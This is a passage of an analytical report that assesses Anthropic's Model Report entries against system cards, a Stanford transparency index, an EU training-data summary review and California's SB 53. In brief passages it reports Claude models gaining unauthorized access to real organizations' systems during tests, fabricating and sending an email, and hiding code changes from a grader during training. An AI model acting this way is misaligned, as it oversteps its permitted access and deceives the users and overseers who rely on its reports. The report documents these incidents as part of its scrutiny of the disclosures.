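The later entries are also vague about the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of alignment risk in August 2026. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explained in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The entries mention only the tests, so readers could conclude that nothing happened outside them.

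The account of outside testing is similarly brief. In the Opus 5.5 entry, Anthropic states that the model does not cross the RSP threshold for automating AI research, and that testing by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, produced findings consistent with this. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic's sentence does not contradict this, and the system card has a similar one, but a reader could easily conclude that METR had confirmed that the model does not cross the threshold.

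In the same paragraph of the entry, Anthropic writes that it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, but it doesn't say how close it is to one. In November, Mowshowitz cited a newer METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the relevant threshold. He was criticizing that decision and the system card, not the Model Report, but his criticism shows why a figure would have been useful.

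### Unfavorable results in the entries

Anthropic publishes bad news in the entries, some of it specific. Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more likely than earlier models to take unwanted shortcuts when a task was impossible. For example, when asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it occasionally wrote one with invented information and sent it. Anthropic added that changing the model's instructions effectively fixed the problem.

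The Sonnet 5.5 entry is probably the most balanced. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than Sonnet 5, but also more right ones. This put its overall score above Sonnet 5's but below those of the other Claude models tested. Anthropic also discloses that during training it saw Claude hide code changes from the system that graded its work. When Anthropic later asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarize records of such sessions, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

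Several entries include criticism of how the models handled sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way to cope, though in answers that discouraged it overall. Opus 5 could be long-winded with people in distress. Opus 4.7 noted that a supposed creative-writing request was moving toward extremist recruitment but kept writing the scenes.

Anthropic also makes the summaries easier to check by linking every entry to the full system card. The entries for Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cite specific sections, so a reader can go from a one-sentence result to the full test without searching hundreds of pages. Some passages need little checking because they closely follow the card's wording. For example, the RSP section for Opus 5 opens with nearly the same sentence as the system card.

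### Copying errors

The entries contain mistakes that suggest hurried copying. The Sonnet 5 entry attributes its results to the "Claude 4.8 system card", a phrase that also appears in the Opus 4.8 entry. In the Opus 4.5 entry, Anthropic writes that Opus 4.5 performed as well as or better than Opus 4.5 in ten risk areas. The Mythos 5.1 entry credits a benchmark partly to "UC Santa 50 Barbara". The system card's section on that benchmark starts on page 50, so someone probably pasted the page number in with the text.

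Such slips show that nobody proofread the page very carefully, but they are weak evidence about the tests themselves, and they don't all favor Anthropic. The Opus 4.8 entry, for example, says that the rate at which a model failed to report problems with its code fell from 27.6% to 3.7%, and calls this a five-fold improvement when it was more than seven-fold.

Under "Agentic Coding", the Fable 5.1 entry has a sentence about influence campaigns that belongs in the Mythos 5 entry, where it also appears. It says that a version of Mythos 5 with reduced safety training did worse than Opus 4.8 at running simulated campaigns. The error could mislead readers about Fable 5.1, because that model's system card reports a more worrying result. The equivalent version of Fable 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result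 inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. The misplaced sentence was still in the entry on 30 November 2026, almost three months after the card came out.

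## What outside assessments and disclosure laws show to be missing

Comparing an entry with its system card can't reveal what Anthropic leaves out of both, so readers also need a list of what should be disclosed, written by someone else.

Researchers have checked Anthropic's disclosures against two lists of what AI developers should make public. A team from Stanford and three other universities scored what the company had published about Claude 4, and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin graded the public summary of training content for Claude Opus 5. Two laws, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, add further lists. Nobody seems to have scored the Model Report itself, and hardly any published criticism names it. If an entry in the report lacks an item on one of these lists, the entry is incomplete by that standard, but Anthropic may have published the information elsewhere.

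### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. An indicator is a question about disclosure, such as whether the company has published the size of a model's training data. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

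Anthropic completed a report for the index in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers gathered its disclosures themselves with help from an AI agent that ran on Claude 4. Anthropic could still comment on the draft scores, and Stanford CRFM includes many of the company's explanations in the published results.

Anthropic scored 46 points in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the fourth-highest score. IBM came first with 95, the average was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic scored five points more in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and the researchers made others stricter, so the lower score may not mean the company became less open. The project's website lists no later edition, and Anthropic has since retired the newest Claude models that the index scored.

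Anthropic scored above average for disclosures about how people use the model and under what rules (26 of 36 points) and about the model and its release (17 of 30). For the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, it earned 3 of 34 points, compared with an average of about 9. It earned those three points for listing the ways it acquires data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it, and for telling users how it may train on their data.

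The table below sets the main gaps beside the Sonnet 5.5 entry, as an example of what the hub offers now.

| Subject | Anthropic's disclosures on Claude 4, as scored in 2025 | Sonnet 5.5 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | Missing | Missing |
| Mix of languages and subjects in the data | Missing | Missing |
| Largest sources of licensed, human-made and synthetic data | Missing | Broad types of data only |
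| Crawler's name and how to block it | Disclosed | Missing |
| Amount of computation, number of chips, training time | Missing | Missing |
| Cloud provider | Google and Amazon named, but not which trained Opus 4 | Missing |
| Energy, carbon emissions and water | Missing | Missing |
| Number of parameters and architecture | Missing | Missing |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Missing | Missing |

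Scored on its own, the Sonnet 5.5 entry would probably earn one of the 34 points for resources, for its list of data types. It repeats a phrase from the Claude 4 system card, which mentioned several methods of cleaning data, "including deduplication and classification". In 2025, the researchers gave Anthropic no point for that description, partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete.

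The Model Report contributed a little to the score. Stanford CRFM cites some part of the Transparency Hub for about fifteen indicators, including one on enforcement figures. Its clearest quotation from the Model Report is the list of places where people could use Claude 4, which helped Anthropic earn a point for disclosing its distribution channels. New entries lack that list, but Anthropic would probably earn the same point for its developer documentation.

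Many of these gaps are common across the industry. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. Such overlap was the issue behind Anthropic's correction about ARC-AGI-1. Ten of the companies disclosed nothing about environmental impact.

IBM showed that a high total was possible, but its position differs from Anthropic's because its model, whose cost it put at $10 million, was probably far less expensive to train than Claude. Wan and colleagues noticed that companies were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power.

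Some of the scoring was also strict. Anthropic named several outside organizations that had tested Claude 4 before release, including Apollo Research and the US and UK government institutes, but got no point because it had not disclosed the terms of the testing. It did get a point for acknowledging that it does not watermark Claude's text.

Anthropic's disclosures on risk compare well with other companies' in the index. It was one of only four companies that tested a model's risks before release and published the results at launch, and one of three that reported how well their safeguards worked. The entries share this strength because they contain both kinds of results.

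### The EU summary of Opus 5's training data

The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content so that copyright holders and others can find out whether a developer may have used their material, and act on it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the official template into a test with 242 scored questions. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness depends on whether people can easily find and navigate the information and whether the intended readers can understand it.

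On 4 August 2026, two days after the EU could begin enforcing the requirement, the AI Accountability Lab gave the Opus 5 summary 56.45% (a C) for transparency and 48.92% (a D+) for usefulness. The summary was perfectly consistent but scored only 39.67% for completeness.

The lab's main complaint was that Anthropic described the data only at a high level:

- Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the only dataset it describes individually.
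- It describes its crawler adequately but says too little about what the crawler collected.
- It lists neither the services that supplied user data nor the models that generated synthetic data.
- It gives little detail on how it keeps up with people's requests about their rights.

Where the template asks for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic's summary lists types of site, such as technical documentation and math sites, and domain endings, such as .com and .org, but names no websites. The owner of a news site could not tell from this whether Anthropic had used the site's articles.

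The lab gave the section on private data sources 100% for usefulness but only about 35% for transparency. It judged that section's usefulness on comprehension alone, so a few clear sentences with little information could get full marks. These are also the lab's own grades, and the EU's AI Office may judge the summary differently.

For all its faults, the summary contains much more than the few sentences on training data in the Opus 5 entry.

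| Subject | Opus 5 entry | Public summary for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Missing | More than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and more than 1 billion images |
| Latest data | No date | Some collected up to July 2026 |
| Named public sources | None | Common Crawl, plus datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Web crawling | No details | ClaudeBot, from March 2024 to July 2026 |
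| User data | Listed without conditions | Chats and coding sessions from users who report feedback or bugs, or who otherwise allow it |
| Data from staff | Missing | May include employees' use of internal versions |
| Printed material | Missing | Some text from physical copies that Anthropic acquired |

According to the summary, "user data" does not mean everyone's conversations, though the entry doesn't specify this. But pressing the thumbs-down button counts as reporting feedback, so a user may share a chat for training without changing any privacy setting.

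Anthropic's developer documentation gives May 2026 as Opus 5's training data cutoff, two months before the latest date in the summary. Neither the summary nor the entry explains the difference. The later material may be data from the final stages of training, such as people's ratings of answers, that added little knowledge of recent events.

The summary also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for leaving such facts out. In 2025, when the Stanford researchers asked about the size of the training data and the main public datasets, Anthropic said both were proprietary. A year later, when the law required an answer, it published a minimum size for Opus 5's data and named Common Crawl. These answers are still too vague for the Stanford index, which requires a figure rounded to one significant digit. But they show that Anthropic can publish a rough answer without giving away the details, and it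 could put the same answer in the entry.

### California's transparency report

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The Legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency but that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. The law firm ZwillGen lists seven basic items for the report and three more for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic.

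A developer can meet these requirements by publishing a system card or model card, so Anthropic does not need the Model Report to comply. Comparing the Sonnet 5.5 entry with the list shows only how close the short summary comes to meeting the requirements on its own.

| Item | Sonnet 5.5 entry |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | Yes, since the entry is on it |
| A way to contact the developer | No |
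| Release date | Month and year only |
| Languages supported | No |
| Types of output | Yes: text, including text-based artifacts, and diagrams |
| Intended uses | Yes, in general terms: everyday tasks, bug fixes, documents, slides and spreadsheets |
| Restrictions on use | Through a link to the Usage Policy |
| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Partly: chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and AI research, but not cyberattacks |
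| Results of those assessments | Yes, for the risks covered |
| Whether outside evaluators took part | No |

The entry does fairly well on the harder items but omits some of the easiest, such as the supported languages and a contact address, which Anthropic could add in two lines. The missing statement about outside evaluators matters more, because without it a reader can't tell whether anyone outside Anthropic checked the conclusions. The Opus 5.5 entry at least mentions METR's testing. The cybersecurity gap is also significant, since Anthropic's own framework for complying with SB 53 covers cyberattacks.

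A Hub entry would also be unreliable as a transparency report because it may appear too late. The law ties the report to the model's release, and Fable 5.2 still had no entry three weeks after it came out. Its system card was a better candidate for the report.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data used to train a system before making it available to Californians, according to the introduction to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The Sonnet 5.5 entry has three sentences about training data and doesn't link to any such documentation. As with SB 53, this gap in the entry is not evidence that Anthropic has failed to comply.

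### A resemblance to the EU's Annex XII

Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists what a developer must tell companies that want to build its model into their own products. The list closely resembles the Model Report's original twelve fields. Both cover what the model is for, acceptable uses, the release date, how people get access, integration with other software, architecture, types of input and output, and training data.

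The annex also calls for the number of parameters, the license and the maximum size of inputs and outputs, none of which had a field in Anthropic's June 2025 table. The table included a knowledge cutoff, which the annex does not mention.

There is little evidence that Anthropic designed the table around the annex. The headings would suit any description of an AI model, and Anthropic said it built the hub to serve several disclosure frameworks. In September 2026 it also removed the fields on access and software integration from new entries, although both have counterparts in the annex. It could do so without breaching the annex, which requires developers to give the information to business customers but not to publish it.

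### How well Anthropic's replies hold up

Few critics name the Model Report, so Anthropic has rarely had to defend it. Its replies concern its disclosures in general, and some are better defenses of the report's entries than others.

Every entry links to the full system card, which makes up for some of the entry's omissions. The cards cover test results and outside evaluators at length, and they fill most of the gaps found in the SB 53 exercise. But the Stanford researchers read the Claude 4 card and did not find the amount of training data, computing power or energy there either.

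Trade secrecy is Anthropic's most common reason for withholding information. In the Stanford results, the company repeatedly says it does so "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The argument is strongest for computing power, since those figures could help rivals estimate how Anthropic trains its models. It also applies to energy. Stanford CRFM calculates energy use from the amount of computation in its sample answer, so a competitor could use an energy figure to estimate computation. Carbon and water figures carry a similar risk.

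Secrecy can also protect a company from lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright litigation discourages developers from describing their training data, and they note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. That explains the company's caution, but the secrecy makes it harder for writers to find out whether Claude was trained on their books.

Anthropic also cites security. It keeps some tests private because the questions contain dangerous information, or because a future model might see them in training, which would make the tests less useful. Both reasons are sensible. The company also objects to publicizing security incidents, saying this would show attackers its weak points. But it has published a detailed account of how it protects its models from theft, which earned it a point in the index. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosure at that level reduces security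 little, if at all.

Anthropic questioned whether a few indicators, such as the number of customers with early access, had anything to do with responsible development. That objection is fair if the index measures safety, but as a measure of openness it has to include facts that matter to people with other concerns, such as publishers who want to know which data Anthropic licensed.

Anthropic has argued against rigid disclosure standards, warning in its policy proposal *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* that methods for evaluating models can be out of date within months. The Stanford index partly supports this, since only nine of its 100 indicators stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 editions. This is a good reason to let the safety tests change from one entry to the next. The argument is much weaker for the languages a model supports, its exact release date and the date of its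 newest training data, which Anthropic could report in the same way for every model.
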